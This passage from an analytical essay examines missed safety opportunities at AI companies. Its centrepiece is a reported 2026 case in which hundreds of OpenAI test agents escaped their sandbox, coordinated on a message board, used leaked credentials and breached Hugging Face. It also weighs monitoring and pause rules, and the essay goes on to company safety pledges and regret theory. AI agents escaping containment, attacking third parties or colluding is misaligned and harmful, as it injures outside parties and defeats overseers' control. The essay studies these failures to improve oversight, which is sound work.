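1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ = 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

so the company gave up an 87 per cent chance of preventing the breach. But suppose all four would have succeeded or failed for one shared reason, such as whether anybody owned the signal, meaning that it was somebody's job to act on signs that agents were misbehaving. Then four chances are worth no more than one, and the total is 40 per cent.

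Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50 per cent probability that the signal has an owner, and that each of the four chances works 80 per cent of the time with an owner and never without one. Each chance alone then has a 40 per cent probability of working, and the probability that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴), or just under 50 per cent. A fifth alarm of the same kind would raise this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas making sure that the signal has an owner would raise it to 99.8 per cent. A company that mistakes a shared failure for a run of bad luck will therefore tend to add more alarms when it needs to give somebody the job of answering them.

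There is good evidence that the failures at OpenAI had something in common. Two groups saw the message board, but the leaders who needed to know about it on 5 July were unaware of it. OpenAI's planned remedies include deciding which teams must respond to such behaviour and who may stop a run. If the *New York Times* report is right, pressure to finish the tests was another shared influence.

However, staff did act on 5 July, and their repairs failed partly because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about, so the problem was technical as well as organisational. The chances on 5 and 7 July also overlap, since the restart relied on what responders had found two days before. Counting them as one reduces even the independent estimate to 78 per cent.

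If each opportunity had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the attack, the combined figure was probably closer to 40 than to 87. The individual figures are the weakest part of the estimate. The opportunity in May might have had a better chance than the others because it could have changed the model's training, but only if the warning had reached people willing to interrupt that training. The estimate also needs to specify how long the attack would have to be held off to count as prevented. Stopping the tests in June might only have delayed it until August, perhaps with a more capable model, unless OpenAI had used the time to build a better sandbox.

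### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. This kind of monitoring automatically examines an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour.

A competent monitor could plausibly have caught the agents in time. They had been on the internet for more than three days, and using the new message board for two and a half, before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face. They were also remarkably open in their reasoning, which would have given a monitor plenty of evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked key, "potentially outside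 intended scope".

But OpenAI improved its monitor after the breach. For its review of old runs, it raised the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the behaviour in this incident. It is unclear how many of these improvements are in the system the claim refers to. If they all are, OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident that had helped shape it, and the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack.

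A better test would be to run the June version of the monitor, unchanged, on the July transcripts and count how often it raises false alarms on harmless runs. OpenAI has published no such result. The June version matters for judging the missed opportunity because OpenAI could have used it at the time.

An alert also does not stop a run by itself. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. Its new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. This counterfactual is better supported than the claim about monitoring because the times are known. But it assumes that OpenAI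 would have classed the alert as severe and that staff could have stopped the right runs quickly. OpenAI says it is still developing tools for stopping runs this way.

### Would production settings have prevented it?

The other claim is about OpenAI's production settings, the instructions and software that surround its models when customers use them. After the breach, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with these settings. The blog post attributes this to the settings for ChatGPT. One passage of the technical report gives a similar figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and describes the experiments as preliminary. Neither document gives the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "can" leaves open whether the figure is typical or the best result.

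Even if every agent became 100 times less likely to attack, the chance of an incident could fall by much less. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of starting an attack that others can join. At least one almost certainly will. If the chance per agent falls to 0.01 per cent, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, which is roughly a tenfold improvement. If the chance per agent were initially 10 per cent, a 100-fold cut would still leave a 63 per cent chance of an attack.

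The agents copied one another. Forlini reports that about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. A single agent posted the 14 credentials. Production settings might have made the others less willing to use them, but a test of agents working alone would not measure that.

Using production settings would also have interfered with the test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do without them, and some production safeguards block hacking tasks altogether. An instruction to leave other companies' systems alone would have interfered much less. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included such an instruction.

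OpenAI also tried its auto-review tool on a set of runs from the incident. The tool uses a second model to check certain actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not mention adjusting the tool with hindsight, which makes this result somewhat more convincing than the one for the monitor. But something had gone wrong in all of these runs, so the result does not show how often auto-review would interrupt an ordinary hacking test, where many permitted actions also look dangerous.

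### A rare combination or a predictable result

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it lists are impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

These three conditions were closely connected. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so agents were bound to get stuck whenever OpenAI ran the full set. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from those 198, which suggests that agents went there because they were stuck. Three independent conditions that each occur in one test in ten will coincide in only one test in a thousand, so assuming independence can make a disaster look much less likely than it was.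 The same assumption can also overstate the value of four missed chances.

The agents that first tried to escape in May had been given training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally broken. The company says it is difficult to ensure that every task in such large training runs is solvable. A safety plan that depends on every task being solvable is therefore likely to fail again.

OpenAI's case is stronger if it means that an attack of this size was rare. It calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation, and smaller escapes had not grown into anything similar. But the smaller escapes were not rare. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. These were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed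 cyberattacks.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before it. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit was reported. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but if every major lab has identified the challenge, it is hard to attribute the breach to a rare combination of events.

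In late May, it was easy to foresee that agents would get onto the internet again, because they had just done it. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would break into Hugging Face together, so calling the breach "entirely foreseeable" goes too far the other way. Hindsight bias makes the two predictions seem closer in difficulty than they were. Still, the repeated escapes were reason enough to act, which is all that a missed safety opportunity requires.

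Some press accounts are imprecise about what OpenAI knew and what it has admitted. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew about the escapes in late May. A team within OpenAI knew, and the failure to pass that knowledge on was a large part of the problem. The headline also overstates the admission, since OpenAI said only that early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

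OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they "should have". Only the second wording accepts that OpenAI made a mistake. For the warnings in May and June, "should" is the better word, because passing them on would have taken almost no effort and did not require anyone to predict an attack on Hugging Face. The restart on 7 July is harder to judge, because the people who approved it lacked information that their colleagues had. They did know that their test environment had just failed, and OpenAI has not explained why two days seemed long enough to be confident in the new one.

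## Missed chances that never cause an incident

OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and outsiders know this because its agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. If the agents had found nothing worth attacking, nobody outside the company would have heard of that decision. Most missed safety opportunities probably never cause an incident, so outsiders never hear of them. Companies learn mainly from their incidents, which are a biased sample of their decisions.

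### What incident reviews leave out

Suppose that over two years a company skips 100 planned safety tests, and incidents follow three of those skips. The company reviews the three and nobody looks at the other 97. With invented numbers, the reasons for skipping might look like this:

| Reason for skipping | Tests skipped | Incident followed (reviewed) | No incident (never examined) |
|---|---|---|---|
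| Launch deadline | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Staff thought the test unnecessary | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Test equipment did not work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 3 | 97 |

Reviewers who see only the three incidents will think that deadlines cause two-thirds of skipped tests, when they cause 40 per cent. They will never learn that broken equipment caused ten skips. Even if each of those ten had a 3 per cent chance of leading to an incident, there was a 74 per cent chance that none would, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that broken equipment is harmless.

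The three reviews also can't show whether skipping tests did any damage. Suppose the company ran the planned test before 900 other releases. If incidents followed 9 of them, the rate was 1 per cent, a third of the rate after a skipped test. If incidents followed 27, the rate was 3 per cent with or without the test, and skipping made no visible difference. In both cases, each of the three files would show a skipped test shortly before an incident, and reviewers would be tempted to blame the skip. Even comparing all the releases can mislead, because staff may mostly skip tests on releases that look safe, which would make skipping seem less dangerous than it is.

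### The uncounted cost of caution

When a company delays a release and nothing goes wrong, the delay may have prevented an incident or it may have been unnecessary. In the earlier example, a test for faulty updates delayed 9.8 sound updates for every 1.6 faulty ones it caught. A company that reviews only its incidents counts neither kind of delay, so it doesn't know what it gains or loses by being cautious. Its safety staff can keep believing that every delay prevented a disaster, while its product staff think all of them were a waste.

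Anthropic has had this problem with its safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, which it strengthened in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says some models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had crossed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls the cost of the safeguards reasonable but gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether the precaution was worth it.

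### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Some missed chances become public without an incident, usually because a company had promised to do something. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

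In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, the company disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

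According to one of these people, OpenAI never defined how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the first two readings but fits the third, which is the most generous to OpenAI. Under that reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team, because most of the 20 per cent was not yet due.

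OpenAI failed to do what most people would have understood it to promise, but it is less clear that this was a missed safety opportunity. The company could have supplied the chips, and it had given a reason to do so when it announced that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. But nobody knows what those ideas would have achieved, as with most research that a company doesn't fund. Outsiders can argue about the case only because OpenAI put a number in its promise and because insiders talked to reporters, though some of those insiders were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares. When a company turns down a safety team's request without having promised anything, there is usually no public record of it.

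### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, required stricter safeguards when models reached set levels of capability. PC Gamer quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

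Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its post, Anthropic adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company might be able to meet the strictest requirements. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

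Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this clarification doesn't commit it to pausing.

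The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asks Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and its reviewers accuse the companies of moving the goalposts. The institute also complains that AI companies that say they would support a pause would do so only if their rivals stopped at the same time, and that none commits to going first.

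The two sides disagree mainly about what competitors would do if a leading company paused. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would take that company's place. But the old pledge was worth keeping, despite its drawbacks, if a pause would shame rivals or push governments to act. There is little direct evidence, since Anthropic says no developer has paused while the others continued.

Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the capability levels that would have caused the difficulty, so the rewrite did not cancel a pause that was already due. But the change makes some future missed chances harder to recognise. Training a more powerful model without the required safeguards would have plainly breached the old policy but may comply with the new one, so a critic would have to find fault with Anthropic's reasoning. To its credit, the company has promised to publish more of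 that reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers can look for broken promises without waiting for something to go wrong. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights, and gave a point where the company's public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

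The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the second figure must be wrong. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored more than two points out of three, the average can't exceed 21 per cent.

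A low score may only mean that a company published little, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company can also score high despite a missed chance. Their evidence ran to the end of 2024, more than seven months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, but OpenAI still got the point for advancing AI safety research because the indicator only required it to have published some. Documents that a company chooses to release are also unlikely to mention the chips it refused to provide.

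At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 that existed on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure written commitments, and a company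 could do better or worse in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, assesses what AI companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend heavily on the graders' judgment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights.

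### Making silent missed chances visible

Finding the missed chances that nobody promised to take requires looking inside the company. The simplest aid is a decision log. Whenever staff skip a planned test or turn down a proposed precaution, they record who decided, what they knew, and why, before anyone knows the outcome. In the invented company above, the log would have had 100 entries, including the ten about broken equipment. A log of precautions taken, with the time each one took, would help with the opposite error.

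Writing the entry at the time keeps hindsight bias out of it. Similarly, since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, so that readers can check whether the researchers later changed what they were measuring. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. Such records would show what people and models did, but might not include the reasons for leaving something undone.

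A log should also record dissent. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to investigate and document the reports, and updates its board on them every quarter. Its Risk Reports go to the board with internal reviewers' comments. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Even if OpenAI keeps it, reviewers could learn a good deal from a list of the times leaders used it.

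Dissent is only useful if people dare to write it down. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. The researchers say they were given reasons that Wiblin calls weak, while OpenAI says there was a larger breach of trust that it won't specify. Colleagues who can't tell why the three were fired may be more careful about what they put in writing. There is also little proof that formal dissent improves decisions. The US State Department has had an official channel for dissent since 1971, which shows that a large organisation can tolerate one.

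Forecasts allow a company to learn from its uneventful releases. Suppose staff give each of 100 releases a 3 per cent chance of a serious fault. If three releases have one, the forecasts look about right. If ten do, the staff were almost certainly too optimistic, because independent risks of 3 per cent would produce ten or more faults only about once in a thousand such sets of releases. Weather forecasters improve partly because they can check their probabilities against the weather every day. An AI company makes far fewer releases, and could not realistically make enough to confirm a forecast of one catastrophe in 10,000. It would do better to forecast more frequent events, such as whether an outside tester will find a way around a safeguard within a month. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to include an overall assessment of risk, but not probabilities that anyone could score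 later.

Random audits deal with the selection problem most directly. An auditor could choose 20 of the 97 unexamined skips at random and run the missing tests on saved copies of the models. If ten of the 97 tests would have found a serious fault, the auditor would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. The US tax authority also audits some returns at random, because auditing only suspicious ones would not show how much tax goes unpaid overall. Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record errors that cause no harm. These examples show that such audits are practical, but AI companies would still have to find out whether they reduce incidents.

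Anthropic has done something close to this, without the random choice. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review from October 2024, not prompted by any incident, of how well it had followed its own rules. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated those abilities. The company judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its tests, and it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

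Its current policy requires a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy also requires it to revisit some decisions to use a new model internally and ask whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. That is a good way to learn, but it is prone to hindsight bias. The policy does not include random audits. Auditing is weaker still in most of the other frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors.

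### Legal exposure and slower work

A company's lawyers may object to all of this. A log entry such as "we knew of the risk and went ahead" could help anyone who sues the company, and California is already suing OpenAI over warnings it allegedly ignored. Specific promises also carry legal risk. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which are already common in many frameworks.

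But a company without a log still has emails, alerts and chat messages, and after an incident the most alarming of them tend to come out first. A log puts the reasons for a decision next to the warning. In the earlier example, the company that released an update with a 6 per cent risk of a fault could use its entry to show that its decision was sound, while the entry of the company that went ahead at 14 per cent would be evidence against it. So the legal objection is strongest for companies that expect to make decisions they can't defend, and that gives the public little reason to accept it. Legal protection for candid safety reports could reduce the legal risk for other companies.

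The complaint that records slow work down can be partly tested by estimating the hours involved. At 15 minutes each, 100 log entries would take 25 hours over two years. Running 20 skipped tests would take much longer, but a company can choose a smaller sample, or audit only the releases where a fault would do the most harm. Rigid rules can still do damage. Anthropic says that its three-day delay gave staff time to improve the evaluations, and that a strict three-month interval encouraged rushed work. With a log, staff could have missed the deadline and written down why.

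## Whether regret changes what people choose next

People can learn from a decision log or a random audit that they missed a chance to reduce risk, but they still have to choose differently next time. Regret is one thing that might make them do so.

Research on decisions uses "regret" in more than one sense. Experienced regret is the feeling, after a choice, that another available option would have been better. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes people who feel it as blaming themselves and wanting to undo what they did. Anticipated regret is regret that a person expects to feel later and takes into account when choosing. Economists also use "regret" for the gap between what an option brought and what the best rejected option would have brought, which an analyst can calculate whether or not anyone feels regret.

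Suppose a manager must decide whether to release an update that has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault. A delay causes a loss of 1 unit but lets the team find and fix any fault.

| | Update is sound (95%) | Update is faulty (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | −16 |
| Delay | −1 | −1 |

Releasing has an expected loss of 0.8 units, slightly better than delaying. The regret from releasing a faulty update is 15, and the regret from delaying a sound one is 1. Under an old rule called minimax regret, the manager finds the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smaller, which here means delaying. The rule ignores probabilities, so it would favor delaying even if the chance of a fault were one in a million. Zeelenberg and Pieters note that critics think the rule is too pessimistic for most decisions and perhaps useful only when nobody can estimate the odds.

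### Adding regret to the value of an outcome

In 1982 economists published a theory that does use the probabilities. Loomes and Sugden set it out in *Regret Theory*, and Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, developed a similar idea separately. They proposed that people value an outcome partly by comparing it with what the other choice would have brought. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is

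*x* + *R*(*x* − *y*)

where *x* is the value of what the person got and *y* is the value of what the other option would have given them. *R* is zero when the two are equal, negative when the other option would have been better (regret), and positive or zero when it would have been worse (rejoicing). The person multiplies each adjusted value by its probability, adds them up for each option, and picks the option with the higher total.

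If *R* is a straight line, regret never changes a choice between two options, because it only widens whatever difference was already there. It matters when large gaps hurt more than in proportion. Suppose the manager in the example loses 0.04 times the square of the gap whenever the other option would have been better, and gets no pleasure from having been right. Releasing a faulty update then adds 0.04 × 15², or 9 units of regret, while delaying a sound one adds only 0.04. The totals are

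release: −0.8 − (0.05 × 9) = −1.25

delay: −1 − (0.95 × 0.04) ≈ −1.04

so the manager delays, although releasing has the lower expected cost.

Bell thought this kind of choice could be reasonable. If people suffer from regret, they may want to give up some money to avoid it, and a theory that includes regret might give them better advice as well as better predictions. That is a fair defence of someone choosing with their own money, but a weaker one of the manager, whose feelings matter little compared with what is at stake for users and the company. Regret could also distort the decision in the other direction, for example if the manager would regret being late to market more than releasing a fault that mostly harms strangers.

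A manager can compare a decision with the alternative only after learning what the alternative would have brought. Bell's 1983 paper *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* discusses cases where people never learn this. A manager who skips a safety test usually doesn't find out what it would have shown, so if no incident follows, there is nothing obvious to regret.

According to Zeelenberg and Pieters, there is good evidence that people feel regret over forgone outcomes and take it into account beforehand, but direct tests of regret theory's predictions have had mixed results. One prediction is that a choice between two options depends on which of their outcomes would occur together, because people compare those outcomes. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, but in 1993 Starmer and Sugden (one of the theory's inventors) found that much of the effect came from how the experimenters had described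 the options. People gave an outcome more weight when the description split it into two smaller chances.

Regret is also hard to isolate. *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret* (Bell, 1985) responds to a critic who argued that measurements of regret might also be picking up disappointment. Someone whose gamble fails may regret not choosing the other option, or may just be disappointed by their luck, and either feeling could make them more cautious.

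### Learning from the option not taken

People can also learn from a forgone result without feeling anything about it. In *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999), every option has a score, called its attraction. After each round, the learner credits the chosen option with its full payoff and each other option with the payoff it would have given, multiplied by a weight, δ, between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, the learner reinforces only choices that have worked, and when δ is 1, missed payoffs count as much as received ones.

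Imagine a company that releases a model and gains 5 units, when a delay would have brought 8. If both attractions start at zero and nothing carries over from earlier rounds, then after one round

attraction of releasing = 5

attraction of delaying = 8 × δ

The learner now favours delaying only if 8δ is greater than 5, so δ must be above 0.625. Below that, the learner favours repeating a release that went well, even though delaying would have been better by 3 units.

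The learner does not always pick the option with the higher attraction. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, use a standard formula, the logit rule, to convert attractions into probabilities. Here the probability of choosing delay next time is

e^(λ × 8δ) / (e^(λ × 8δ) + e^(λ × 5))

where λ is how strongly the learner responds to differences in attraction. With λ set to 1, a learner with a δ of 0.5 would delay 27 per cent of the time, one with a δ of 1 would delay 95 per cent of the time, and one with a δ of 0 would almost never delay.

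Camerer and Ho estimated δ from three datasets of people playing games repeatedly. They fitted the model to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The estimates were generally around 0.5, and at that value most learners in the example would release again.

If the release had instead lost 10 units, its attraction would be −10, and delaying would look better at any value of δ. Even a learner who ignores forgone options (δ = 0) can therefore learn from a disaster. Recognising a missed chance that did no visible harm takes a fairly high δ, which may be one more reason companies learn so little from uneventful releases.

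The 0.5 figure is not universal. Some researchers find that people give forgone payoffs less weight than payoffs they received, perhaps because attention is limited or because direct experience makes a stronger impression. Others find equal weights. The result seems to depend partly on the method, since models that predict only a person's next choice tend to produce a lower weight than models that simulate a long run of choices.

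Grosskopf, Yechiam and Erev (2006), in *Foregone with the wind*, studied people who chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and could learn what the other options would have paid. Other researchers cite their results as evidence that people give equal weight to the payoffs they received and the ones they missed. The extra information could help people find the best option sooner. If 100 buttons each pay a different fixed amount, a person who sees only the payoff of the button they pressed needs about 50 presses on average to find the best one, while a person who sees every payoff knows the best button after one press.

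But the extra information can also make people's choices worse. In an experiment in *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010), the options that paid more in the short term were worse in the long term. Participants who saw what they could have gained at each step did much worse at maximising long-term gains, because the information drew their attention to the short-term advantage.

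Safety work can have the same structure. Suppose a thorough test makes the current release worth 2 units less to a company but makes each of the next five worth 1 unit more, because staff learn from it. Testing gains 3 units overall. A manager who compares each release only with what it would have brought without its own test will see a loss of 2 every time. The comparison is accurate, but a manager with a high δ would wrongly learn from it to skip testing.

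Giving weight to forgone payoffs is of limited use when nobody knows what they were. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can show people exactly what they missed, but a company that released a model has to guess what a delay would have brought, and the people guessing may have wanted the release.

### The Dutch postcode lottery

If people avoid regret they expect to feel, they should behave differently when they know they will find out what they missed. Two Dutch lotteries provide an unusual chance to check this outside the laboratory. In the National State Lottery, players buy numbered tickets, and someone who didn't buy one never learns whether it would have won. In the Postcode Lottery, the ticket number is the player's postcode. When a postcode wins, residents who bought tickets get prizes, and those who didn't can see what they would have won.

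*Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004) compared the Postcode Lottery with the State Lottery in four studies. The studies asked non-students about lotteries they could really enter, whereas earlier experiments had mostly asked students about imaginary choices. Anticipated regret influenced decisions about the Postcode Lottery more than decisions about the State Lottery. According to the later review, envy of neighbours who won could not account for the effects.

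Nobody assigned people to one lottery or the other at random. The Postcode Lottery also gives money to charity and has its own advertising, so comparing the two can't completely isolate the effect of regret.

In two experiments reported in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011) offered people a bonus for swapping their lottery ticket for another. Both tickets had the same chance of winning, so the bonus made swapping the better choice, but many people refused. In the first experiment, more people agreed to swap when their original ticket was in a sealed envelope, presumably because they would never find out if they had given away the winning number. In the second, more people swapped when the researchers made it easier to regret keeping the ticket. So anticipated regret influenced real choices, making people more or less willing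 to swap depending on which mistake they expected to discover.

In several studies that Zeelenberg and Pieters review, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, expecting to learn how one of them turned out whichever they chose. They tended to choose that one, even when it was the risky gamble. Regret therefore does not always make people careful. A company that holds back a model while a rival releases a similar one will see what it might have earned, and this could make its managers less willing to wait next time.

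Skipping a safety test is like not buying a State Lottery ticket, because people may never learn what they missed. With random audits, staff would expect to learn about some of their mistakes even if no incident followed, so they might anticipate regret before skipping a test. This is a plausible use of the lottery result, but audits also threaten people's reputations, which might matter more to them than regret.

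### Missing the second chance as well

Tykocinski, Pittman and Tuttle (1995), in *Inaction Inertia*, found that people who miss a good opportunity often pass up the next one. In one scenario, people imagined that they could buy a ski pass for $90 instead of the usual $100, after missing a price of either $80 or $40. Those who had missed the $40 price said they were less likely to buy at $90 than those who had missed the $80 price, although the pass was the same and $90 was still a discount.

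Psychologists disagree about how much of this effect comes from regret. Buying at $90 may remind people of the better offer they missed, and they may hold out to avoid the regret. Or the $40 price may make the pass seem worth less than $90. Holding out can also make sense, because a shop that once sold a pass for $40 may do so again. The effect itself seems fairly solid. Chen and colleagues repeated early experiments of this kind in *Foregone Opportunities and Choosing Not to Act* (2021) and found it again.

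Missed safety opportunities often leave people with a worse second chance. Suppose a company could have built a monitor for its agents in the spring with 10 days of work. By the autumn it has more agents and more kinds of tools to cover, so the same monitor would take 40 days, but it would still avert losses equivalent to 60 days of work. The company should build it, because the gain is 20 days regardless of how long the work would have taken in the spring. Managers affected by inaction inertia would compare the 40 days with the original 10 and turn the project down. Someone proposing the monitor might do better to present it as a new decision and leave out the history.

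No one seems to have tested this on safety decisions, and decisions about buying ski passes are a poor substitute. Skiers who pass up a discount miss only a small treat, while a company that leaves agents unmonitored can face a growing risk. An incident might also change the company's view of the monitor's value so much that the old price no longer matters.

### How regret can help

Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that regret is useful on the whole. Because it hurts, people try to prevent it or repair its cause, and in doing so they may correct the mistake and remember it. Among dissatisfied customers in one of their studies, those who regretted choosing the service tended to switch providers, while those who were disappointed tended to complain and tell other people.

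Landman and colleagues found in 1995 that people who thought about chances they had missed in their own lives were more depressed and anxious than others, but also more likely to imagine changing their lives. This does not show that the thoughts led people to imagine changes, and people who imagine a change may not make it. In a 2002 study, young adults who believed they had controlled a regretted choice tended to try to put it right. Among older adults, the same belief was associated with more intense regret, perhaps because they had fewer chances left to act on it. Regret seems most useful when people will face the same kind of choice again.

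Anticipated regret can also make people prepare better, by looking for more information or taking advice before they decide. People can regret how they decided even when the result was good. Sugden's example is somebody who drives home slightly drunk, arrives safely and regrets it the next morning. In 2005, Pieters and Zeelenberg studied several decisions, including voting in a national election, and found that people felt more regret when they had acted against their intentions, however things turned out.

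Regret over breaking a plan could help a company learn from missed safety opportunities that aren't followed by an incident. If a team has written down that it will run a test before each release, its members have a reason to regret skipping the test whether or not an incident follows. Without the written plan, they probably wouldn't have a reason to regret it until something went wrong.

### Defensive choices and overcorrection

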